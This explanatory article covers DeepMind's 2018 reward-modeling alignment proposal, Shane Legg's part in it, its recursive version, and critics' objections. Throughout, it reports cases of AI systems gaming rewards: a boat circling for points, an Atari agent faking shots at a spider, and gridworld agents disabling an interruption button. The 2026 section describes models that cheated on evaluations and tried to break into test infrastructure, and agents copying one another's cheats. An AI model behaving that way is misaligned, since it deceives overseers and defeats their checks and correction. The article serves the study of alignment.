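# "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" (2018) and Shane Legg's part in it

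## What problem did the paper address, and what was Shane Legg's part in it?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is a November 2018 research paper by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg, who worked together at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google had bought in 2014. It addresses a practical problem in machine learning: engineers can train a program to pursue a score with great skill, but most of the work people want to hand over has no score, only a person with some idea of what they want. The paper proposes having a second program learn a score from that person's feedback and training the first program on it. Programs trained this way would then help people judge more capable ones. The paper sets out a research direction and reports no new experiments.

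Legg, whose name is last of the six on the paper, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of extremely intelligent machines, and by 2017 his job at DeepMind included leading its AI safety work.

### Agents, policies and rewards

"Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" framed its question in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The system is called an agent, and it acts step by step in an environment, such as a game, a computer or the physical world. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as pressing a key or moving a motor. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action based on the history of observations and actions. The agent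 also receives a reward at each step, which is a number produced by a rule called the reward function. Designers often count later rewards for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42, now.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the scheme with a guessing game. In each round, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the designer paid for wrong guesses instead, the same training would teach the agent to guess none or two. The program contains no separate statement of the game's purpose, so the reward function defines the task, and a mistake in it changes the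 task.

Games suit this scheme because they come with a reward function, or something close to one. An Atari game counts points and a match of Go has a winner, so researchers can quickly tell whether a new algorithm is an improvement. Leike and colleagues contrasted this with ordering food, answering email, writing software or running a business, where success is defined only by the intentions of the person who wants the job done, and that person may be unable to spell them out. A year earlier, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had given the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what formula would measure whether a table is clean.

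The usual solution is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with success. Researchers in machine translation, for instance, have long used BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations. Such a measure may work for ranking systems, but Leike and colleagues noted that BLEU and similar measures give degenerate results when optimised directly.

### Move 37 and the circling boat

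A bad reward function leads to behaviour that nobody expected. So, sometimes, does a good one, and this is what makes the problem awkward.

The paper's example of a welcome surprise is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to Google, the program's 37th move in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" credits the move with turning the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg attributed the move to search, not to the records of human games. He said the program had marked it as unlikely but plausible, then found by looking ahead that it was very good.

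OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an unwelcome surprise from an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect this aim, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent settled in a lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

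The 2018 paper only cites this post, as an example of agents exploiting a bug in a simulator. That description fits the boat only loosely, because the game worked as designed and the mistake was to treat its points as a measure of racing. Leike put the boat beside Move 37 in the slides for a 2019 talk, *Scalable agent alignment*, and told the story at length in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He observed that in both cases a system did something a human would not have done. The difference was that Move 37 helped to achieve the goal of the task, winning the game, while the circling did nothing to complete the race.

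A developer therefore cannot prevent the bad surprises by forbidding whatever looks strange, because that would forbid Move 37 too. Clark and Amodei listed imitating human players as one possible remedy. Nearly all players try to finish the course, so an imitator would probably have tried as well. But as Leike argued in the interview, imitation does not give a system the chance to do better than the people it imitates. He concluded that people need a way to communicate the goal and leave the agent free to choose how to reach it.

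### The agent alignment problem

Leike and colleagues called this need the agent alignment problem and put it as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They defined a solution as a policy that produces such behaviour. This differs from the framework Legg had used with Hutter eleven years earlier, in which the environment supplies the reward, so a full description of the environment also fixes the goal. In the 2018 paper, the environment has no reward function, and the user has to communicate the goal. Leike and colleagues deliberately left the form of communication open. The user might demonstrate the task, score the agent's attempts, say which of two attempts was better, or write a reward function by hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a hand-written reward, is therefore a special case.

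The problem's difficulty depends on the task. A complex task involves more details of what the user wants. An agent with a web browser can do more damage than one controlling a single robot arm, and cleaning a room offers more chances for harm than choosing music. The authors think a more capable agent is more likely to produce surprising, unintended behaviour, but may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.

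Legg and his co-authors set three aims for a solution. It should be scalable, so that it keeps working as agents reach and exceed human performance in many fields. It should be economical, because developers would have a reason to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or performed worse. And it should be pragmatic. They wanted a "minimal viable product" rather than an answer to every safety question, and compared this to physics, where scientists have not unified gravity with the other forces but know enough to fly to the moon and build GPS satellites. They thought it enough to be confident that new systems were more aligned than current ones, though a system could meet that standard and still be unsafe if the systems before it were bad enough.

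"Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" covers only the case of one agent and one user. It also leaves out what the authors called the preference payload: whose preferences an agent should serve, how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They called these questions important but held that their approach did not depend on the answers, provided that users could supply enough feedback. The exclusion is still a large one, because an agent that faithfully carried out a malicious user's plans would be aligned by their definition. Leike defended the restriction on the forum LessWrong, where Vika (2018) announced the paper in *New safety research agenda*. He replied to a critic that aligning one agent with one user seemed to him and his colleagues the hardest technical part of the whole problem. The critic then disputed this way of dividing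 the problem.

Legg and his co-authors also stated that they could not guarantee success, and that the paper should not be read as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. The paper lays out the research questions whose answers would show whether the approach scales.

### The authors, and what is on record about Legg

All six authors gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Krueger did the work during an internship and also belonged to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Leike, the first author, spoke for the proposal in public. The LessWrong announcement credited it to "Jan Leike and others", and he answered questions in the comments. In a Future of Life Institute interview in December 2019, he said he led the agent alignment team, which worked on how to scale reward modeling. It was one of three groups within DeepMind's technical AGI safety team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,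 means a machine that can do the range of mental work that people can). The other two studied agents' incentives and how trained agents reach their decisions. According to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind on this line of work.

Legg's individual contribution is not on record. The paper acknowledges several dozen people for discussions and comments but does not list each author's contributions. Leike uses "we" throughout his LessWrong account of how the ideas arose. Legg is listed last, a position that in machine learning often goes to a senior researcher, as he certainly was, but this does not show whether he proposed an idea, wrote a section or supervised the others.

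Legg's interest in AGI safety is much better documented. He told Patel that he had worried about it since well before DeepMind existed, and that at first it was very hard to hire anyone to work on it. DeepMind made its first such hire in "2013 or so". That person had already published on AGI safety but agreed only to a part-time role, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg also said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group". By his own account, then, the group can have been little more than an interest of the founders for the first few years. Legg, himself a founder, was recalling these events a decade later, in answer to a question about whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the power of AI systems.

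The published work begins with a 2007 paper about intelligence rather than safety. In it, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula that adds up the agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. An agent can score highly on this measure whatever its goals are. "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" cites the 2007 paper when explaining what "scalable" has to cover.

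Legg co-wrote three safety papers in 2017. He wrote the one on human preferences with Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Martic and Amodei. It was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that trained agents from people's choices between short video clips. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote DeepMind's post about it, *Learning through human feedback* (2017). They warned there that getting a goal "even a bit wrong" could lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour, the same concern that the 2018 paper addressed seventeen months later.

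The second is more mathematical. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues including Laurent Orseau, Hutter and Legg, separates the true reward of a situation from the reward that the agent observes. A corruption function turns the first into the second. In the opening example, the boat race, the two rewards agree on most of the course, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The paper proves that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well. For any world there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Any true reward a policy gains in one world is lost in the other. In the worst case, therefore, any policy falls short of the best possible true reward by at least half as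 much as the worst policy does. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the shower has a high true reward or the sensor is broken. One remedy the paper examines is to give the agent richer data than its own reward signal, and a person's judgement of its behaviour can be data of that kind.

The third paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), made such failures easy to test. Leike, Martic, Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Orseau and Legg built a set of tiny worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. The way to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50 percent chance of halting the agent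 for the rest of the episode, as a human operator might. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure. The team had expected this because neither algorithm has any mechanism for guessing at a goal it cannot observe, so the result reflects the reward functions more than the algorithms. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses these gridworlds with agents built on language models.

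The gridworlds left out several safety problems, including interpretability and formal verification, because the authors found them hard to express on a grid. They also left out reward learning and the supervision of agents whose work is hard to check, and *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* took up these two problems. Three of Legg's five co-authors on that paper (Leike, Martic and Everitt) had already published safety research with him. Legg was also an author of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), whose first author was Borja Ibarz. It appeared in the same month and supplied the two charts of experimental results in *Scalable Agent Alignment*.

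## How were reward modeling and its recursive form meant to work?

In Leike and colleagues' proposal, a program called the reward model learns from the user's feedback while the agent trains. The agent acts, the user judges some of its behavior, the reward model updates its predictions of those judgements, and the agent trains on the predicted scores. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged yet. The user has to keep giving feedback on these because an agent can learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning.

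### The loop in practice

Legg had helped test such a loop the year before. Christiano and colleagues hid the reward function in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, so the agent could learn the goal only from people's comparisons of video clips. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because a robot whose episodes end when it falls over could learn from that signal to stay upright.

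Each comparison used two clips, one to two seconds long. The person could prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The reward model, a neural network, predicts a reward for every step of a clip, and the sum over clip A is R_A. The two sums then give a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the two sums are equal, the formula gives a probability of 50 percent. If R_A is higher by 1, it gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, and if R_A is higher by 3, it gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When R_A is higher by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the predicted rewards more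 than an expected one.

Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings use the same idea to convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. The model is still in use, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives its error bounds from the same assumption about preferences. One-step reward modeling is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

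Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 percent, however large the gap. Without the allowance, one careless click on an obvious pair would count heavily against a reward model that was right. To save people's time, the team trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

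Most of the feedback came from contractors, who worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. With about 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the standard algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, but it could learn from people rewarding any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, while the others average three or five runs, so some of the differences may be luck.

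These tasks already had reward functions, so the researchers could measure success, but the backflip had none. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. In DeepMind's post on the work, Leike and colleagues listed the backflip among the things that a non-expert's feedback could teach. According to the paper, the researchers gave that feedback themselves, so the experiment is better evidence that the method takes little human time than that non-experts can use it.

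The human time was affordable because people judged only a small part of the agent's behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues estimated at about 0.1 percent in the published version of their paper. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Leike, Legg and their co-authors based the 2018 proposal on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They argued that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They gave no figure for sufficient accuracy, which presumably depends on the task, since a mistake about which ingredients are poisonous does more harm than a mistake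 that spoils a playlist.

The second assumption is that for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he could not do one himself. Leike and colleagues acknowledged an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "no" can take as much work as finding the answer. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

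If evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it, it makes sense to learn the goal separately from the behaviour, which the paper calls the "What?" and the "How?". Someone who teaches by demonstration has to know which actions lead to success. In Go, this means knowing which of a hundred or more moves won the game, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A user who only judges outcomes can leave that problem to the agent, which could then find strategies people wouldn't expect, as AlphaGo did with Move 37.

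The authors also expected the separation to save money, because the user need not comment on every action and engineers can put a better agent into the same setup as algorithms improve. It should make checking easier too, because engineers can compare the reward model's scores with the user's judgements and separately test whether the agent does what the reward model scores highly. Both checks are necessary, because an agent can have the right reward function and still fail to learn the behaviour it rewards.

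The authors hoped that a good enough reward model would remove a class of safety problems at once, including agents interfering with their off switch or causing needless side effects. They offered a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories, meaning sequences of actions and observations, in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids these problems. If H is not empty, a suitable function gives a positive reward every few steps if the agent's history so far belongs to H, and gives zero otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will stay within H.

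The proof assumes that something can already tell which histories belong to H, which is what the reward model has to learn. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, so any user can judge only a tiny fraction of them and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" acknowledges that in practice the reward model must be able to represent the required reward function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and that the trained agent must come close enough to the behaviour in H. The proof does rule out the objection that no reward function could express what the user wants.

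### Helpers for work the user cannot judge

The second assumption does not help if evaluation, though easier than the task, is still too hard for an unaided human. A person can judge a backflip in seconds, but cannot look at a page of machine code, a folded protein or a plan to release a new gene into an ecosystem and say whether the outcome is good.

The paper proposes recursive reward modeling for tasks that the user cannot judge directly. The user first trains an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modeling, on a task simple enough to judge directly. Each agent A_(k−1) then helps the user evaluate outcomes while the user trains the next agent, A_k. It might summarise a large amount of data or solve a smaller problem that the user has separated out. A_(k−1) only has to help with evaluation, and the method works only if this is a simpler and narrower task than the one A_k is learning. The paper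 classes the procedure as a form of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's general scheme for alternately boosting a system's ability and training a new system on the result.

Leike's example in the 2019 interview was an agent that designs computer chips. It produces a schematic so complicated that even an expert in chip design could not fully understand it. But the expert knows what matters in a chip, such as how many calculations it performs per second and how it handles heat. Evaluating the chip on each of these criteria becomes a subtask with its own helper agent. One helper might write a document on the chip's thermal properties, and another might estimate its benchmark performance. The user reads these results and combines them into feedback for the designer agent.

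The thermal document may also be hard to judge. In that case, the user asks what would make such a document good and defines further subtasks for helpers that check it. This continues until a person can evaluate every remaining task directly. The user plans the tree of tasks from the top down, but training starts at the bottom, with the simplest agents, and moves up a level only when the user is satisfied with the agents below.

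The finished tree is too slow to consult every time the chip designer acts. If each evaluation split into four criteria, three levels of helpers would mean 84 subtasks, and five levels would mean 1,364. Leike therefore proposed training a single model to predict the verdict that the helpers and humans would reach together, and using it as the main agent's reward model.

The 2018 paper's example was an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and report on how the characters develop. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, though few could write the novel.

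The list of criteria has to be complete. If nobody thinks to ask about a chip's power consumption, the designer has no reason to keep it low and may increase it to gain speed. Leike expected human experts to write the lists at first, and guessed that this would be enough for many tasks at a "recursion depth of three, or five". Beyond that, people might no longer know how to break an evaluation down. The paper suggests that one agent could then propose a breakdown while another looks for missing criteria, which Leike called "very, very far future stuff".

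### A plan and its worst weakness

Leike and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to support the idea that helpers extend what the user can do. They took the analogy from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two AI systems argue while a human picks the winner.

Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Problems whose answers are quick to check form the class NP. The class P contains those whose answers are also quick to find. One-step reward modeling resembles an NP problem because the agent looks for an x that passes the user's test φ, which has the form "there is an x such that φ(x)". Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, and the 2018 paper cites this as support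 for its second assumption. The support is modest, because there is no quick and exact test for a novel or a business plan.

Now suppose the traveller wants the shortest such trip. A single route is no longer enough proof, because another might be shorter. The claim is now "there is an x such that for all y, x is no longer than y". A second agent can help by searching for a shorter route. If it finds one, the traveller only has to compare two lengths. Each further level of recursion adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula.

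An anonymous reader of Vika's forum announcement could not see how this described recursive reward modeling, and asked where the "for all" was when an agent splits 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums. Leike answered that the example belonged to a different method, one that imitates how an expert reasons. In recursive reward modeling, people divide up the evaluation and leave the task whole. He offered another example, in which one agent proposes a plan x and a second agent proposes its largest weakness, y. The human decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, then uses that to judge the plan. If the verdict is pass or fail, the first agent is looking for a plan that passes no matter which weakness the second raises. The reader found this clarifying.

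The example also shows the main limitation, which is that one weakness can stand in for all the others only if it is the worst. If the second agent overlooks a fatal flaw and raises a minor one, the human may approve a bad plan. Christiano made the more general point in the same thread, calling the analogy "loose" because training does not really find the best action at each step.

Irving and colleagues described a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some large limit. One debater gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, at least one half must have a false count, and the opponent points to it. They split that half again and continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a limit of about a million, this takes about 20 rounds, and the judge never has to count the primes. With perfect play, debates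 of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, later showed that the number of bits of the transcript the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues stressed that these arguments "are analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The results show that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn, but they assume the judge applies the test without error, and human users make mistakes.

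### Errors from level to level

The authors compared their argument for the whole hierarchy to a proof by induction. The user can judge A₁ directly, so A₁ is aligned. If A_(k−1) is aligned, the user can rely on its help to train an aligned A_k. By this argument, every agent in the sequence is aligned, however capable the last one becomes.

Each trained agent is only approximately aligned and passes its errors on to the next, whereas an ordinary induction loses nothing between steps. The paper therefore made its argument conditional on reward modeling producing aligned agents at each step and on the accumulated error staying within bounds. It listed the second condition as an open question.

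If, for example, each level were 95 percent accurate, errors at different levels were independent, and nobody corrected them, accuracy would fall to 86 percent after three levels (0.95³) and 77 percent after five. Leike thought these depths would cover many tasks.

More levels are not always worse, however. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled chains in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. They also multiplied the chances of success at each step, but in their model a smaller gap in ability makes a step easier. In one example, the last system is 500 rating points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the contest between overseer and overseen. Their formula gives a 15 percent chance of success with one step, 18 percent with two and 16 percent with three. They warned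 that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

Leike and his co-authors hoped to reduce the helpers' errors, for instance by using several helpers instead of one or by training agents to look for mistakes. If three helpers are each independently wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time, and five levels of such votes would keep 96 percent accuracy. But helpers trained on the same people's feedback are likely to share some mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all three make. Leike said in December 2019 that his team had not yet done much work on how errors accumulate.

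## What did the authors and their critics think could go wrong?

Errors that build up from level to level matter only if a single level works. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said that if one-step reward modeling failed, nobody could hope to build a whole tree out of it. Most of the difficulties Leike and colleagues listed in 2018 therefore concern the single step. They named five, any of which could stop the method from scaling, and did not claim the list was complete.

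### Five challenges

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | The reward model needs more judgements than anyone can afford | Existing films and text; instructions in ordinary language; questions about the cases where the reward model is least certain |
| Feedback distribution | The agent reaches situations unlike those the user has judged | Feedback throughout training; handing over to a person in unfamiliar situations |
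| Reward hacking | The agent exploits a flaw in how reward is determined | Feedback throughout training; deliberate searches for flaws |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does serious harm before anyone can correct it | Feedback on imagined situations; planning ahead; blocking some actions |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right but the agent's behaviour is not | Deliberate searches for failures; better uncertainty estimates; networks that generalise better |

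Feedback is limited, so the method depends on how well the reward model generalises to situations the user hasn't scored. The authors thought this might get easier as agents improve, because an agent that has already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation may need little feedback to connect them to the user's wishes. They also wanted to use existing material, such as films. They estimated that annotating all the longer films in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in total, would cost some $50 million, at $10 an hour and ten hours of work per hour of film. One way to reduce the feedback needed was to ask the user only about cases where the reward model was uncertain. Christiano and colleagues had tried this with mixed results, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* found that it worked no better than picking clips at random.

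More feedback does not help much if it covers the wrong situations. The reward model has to score situations the agent has never been in, so that the agent seeks out the good ones and avoids the bad, but a neural network's predictions are typically meaningful only for inputs that resemble its training data. Many networks also extrapolate in a straight line beyond that data, so a predicted reward that rises across familiar situations can keep rising without limit in extreme ones, and training pushes the agent towards high predictions. Leike and his co-authors admitted that they did not know what a principled solution would look like. As a stopgap, the system could detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a person, though they noted that doing this reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

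An agent in a simulation can be restarted after even its worst mistake, but in the real world an assistant can send an email it shouldn't have, and a robot can injure someone. The agent has to learn about such outcomes without causing them. The authors suggested that it could learn from users' descriptions of bad outcomes, much as people learn about dangers from stories. An agent that can predict the results of its actions could also have the reward model score those results before it acts.

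They also suggested blocking some actions outright, because an agent may accept a large penalty in return for a larger reward later. A mild case of this occurred in the Atari experiments with Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air. The team had added a small penalty when a game ended, but staying under water gave an agent more time to shoot enemies, and the reward for that outweighed the penalty, so the agents never learned to surface. Blocking prevents such trade-offs, but someone has to know which actions lead to disaster.

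The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward function the agent receives and the one its behaviour seems to maximise. The gap can arise when rewards come too rarely to learn from, training stalls, or the agent explores too little to find the best behaviour. The reward model might then have to make up for the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it further from danger than the user's intentions require.

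### Gaming and tampering

Leike and his co-authors divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games the reward function when it earns a high score for something the user does not want, as in the boat race. It tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the score, for example by altering the user's feedback, the observations that reach the reward model, the reward model's code, or the memory that holds the reward. Super Mario World, for instance, has a flaw that lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory use it to raise its own score.

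A more accurate reward model makes gaming harder but doesn't stop an agent that can bypass it. The authors recommended preventing tampering with secure software and agents that plan using their current reward model. Such an agent would judge a plan to overwrite its score by the reward model it has now, and the plan would score badly because the task would still be undone. The authors found the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived and were not sure it would matter in practice. Gaming worried them more. They thought better reward models could solve it in principle, but called the question of whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

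### The spider that survived

The evidence for that worry came from nine Atari games. The team took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed during training while the true score collapsed.

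Leike described the exploit in Hero in the interview. The player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent stood close to a spider, started to shoot, then turned so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave it a high score, as if the shot were about to hit. Because the spider survived, the agent could keep doing this. The Atari team attributed such exploits to poor timing in the learned reward, which matched the true reward only roughly over intervals as short as the 1.7-second training clips.

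The remedy was to keep giving feedback, so that the reward model could learn from someone marking down the near misses. The team found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. Even with continuing feedback, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips by their true game score, so it could not mistake a miss for a hit. A human judge has to notice the difference, which is fairly easy with a spider and much harder with a chip design.

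The team also compared learned and true reward directly by adding up each over stretches of 1,000 steps. In the charts reproduced in the 2018 paper, the two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The agreement in Hero is surprising. It probably occurred because the charts show an agent that had trained alongside the reward model, while the agent that trained on the frozen model found new behaviour. A reward model can therefore pass this kind of check and still be easy to exploit.

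Some of the disagreement came from the human judges in the remaining experiments. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The contractors presumably wanted neither result. Comparisons also don't show how much better one outcome is than another, since someone who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as someone who prefers 11 to 10.

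### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers now see reward hacking regularly in agents built on language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises that require them to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat some of the time, such as by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer running the test. In one exercise, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which looks much like the tampering that seemed contrived in 2018.

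AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and this behaviour, and concluded that training methods strongly affect it. Cheating rates vary widely among current models, which fits that conclusion. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the tracker's figures for two other models, 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

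Cheating can also spread between agents, which matters for a scheme where agents evaluate one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". These agents only saw the label, whereas the 2018 remedy would use the rejection to retrain the agent, so the result does not refute that remedy. But it suggests that catching a cheat in one helper would not protect the others.

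These studies mostly concern agents that get round a task's rules or automated checks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes a case closer to the spider. A reward model at OpenAI gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar outputs without them. Models trained on these scores began mentioning such creatures more often. OpenAI used their outputs to train newer models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

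### Was the proposal new?

In one of the first reactions, posted under Vika's forum announcement in November 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether the proposal was simply a subset of Paul Christiano's agenda. Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively. If DeepMind was doing the same thing, Wei Dai was glad of the extra resources but disappointed that a more promising, or at least independent, approach was probably not coming.

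Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." While developing the idea, he and his colleagues had understood amplification as a method in which a model learns to imitate an expert's reasoning. He now took it to be a much broader framework that included even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what would fall outside it. He passed the question to Christiano. Leike was the only one of the six authors to reply under his own name, so these answers are not evidence of what Legg thought.

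Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling does fit iterated amplification. The user and the helpers together are the amplified system, and reward modeling trains the new agent on their judgements. He believed the DeepMind team had reached the idea "mostly independently". He said he had meant his framework as a tool for analysis rather than a claim to priority, and expected researchers to arrive at such schemes even without reading his work.

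That addresses the question of credit, but it gives Wei Dai little reason to be less disappointed, because two teams can independently reach plans that fail for the same reason. Christiano wrote that he and Geoffrey Irving expected amplification and debate to either both work or both fail.

### Users outside familiar territory

The authors worried that a reward model could meet situations unlike its training data. Wei Dai's other, more fundamental objection was that the same thing can happen to the user. People's judgement is known to be sound only in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. A very capable agent pursuing reward could change its user's surroundings enough to push the user outside that range, which would make the user's feedback unreliable. Wei Dai could find no discussion of this in the paper.

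Leike called the problem "obviously important" and said that DeepMind was thinking about it, but that it lay outside the paper's scope of one agent and one user. Wei Dai replied that this was not a natural boundary, because the problem arises even with one agent and one user. He asked readers to imagine that the user is an AI whose preferences make sense in a narrow set of situations and are random guesses elsewhere. A second AI maximises those preferences and ends up in a situation where they are random guesses. The second AI is aligned with its user by a naive definition, but he thought many people would find that unacceptable.

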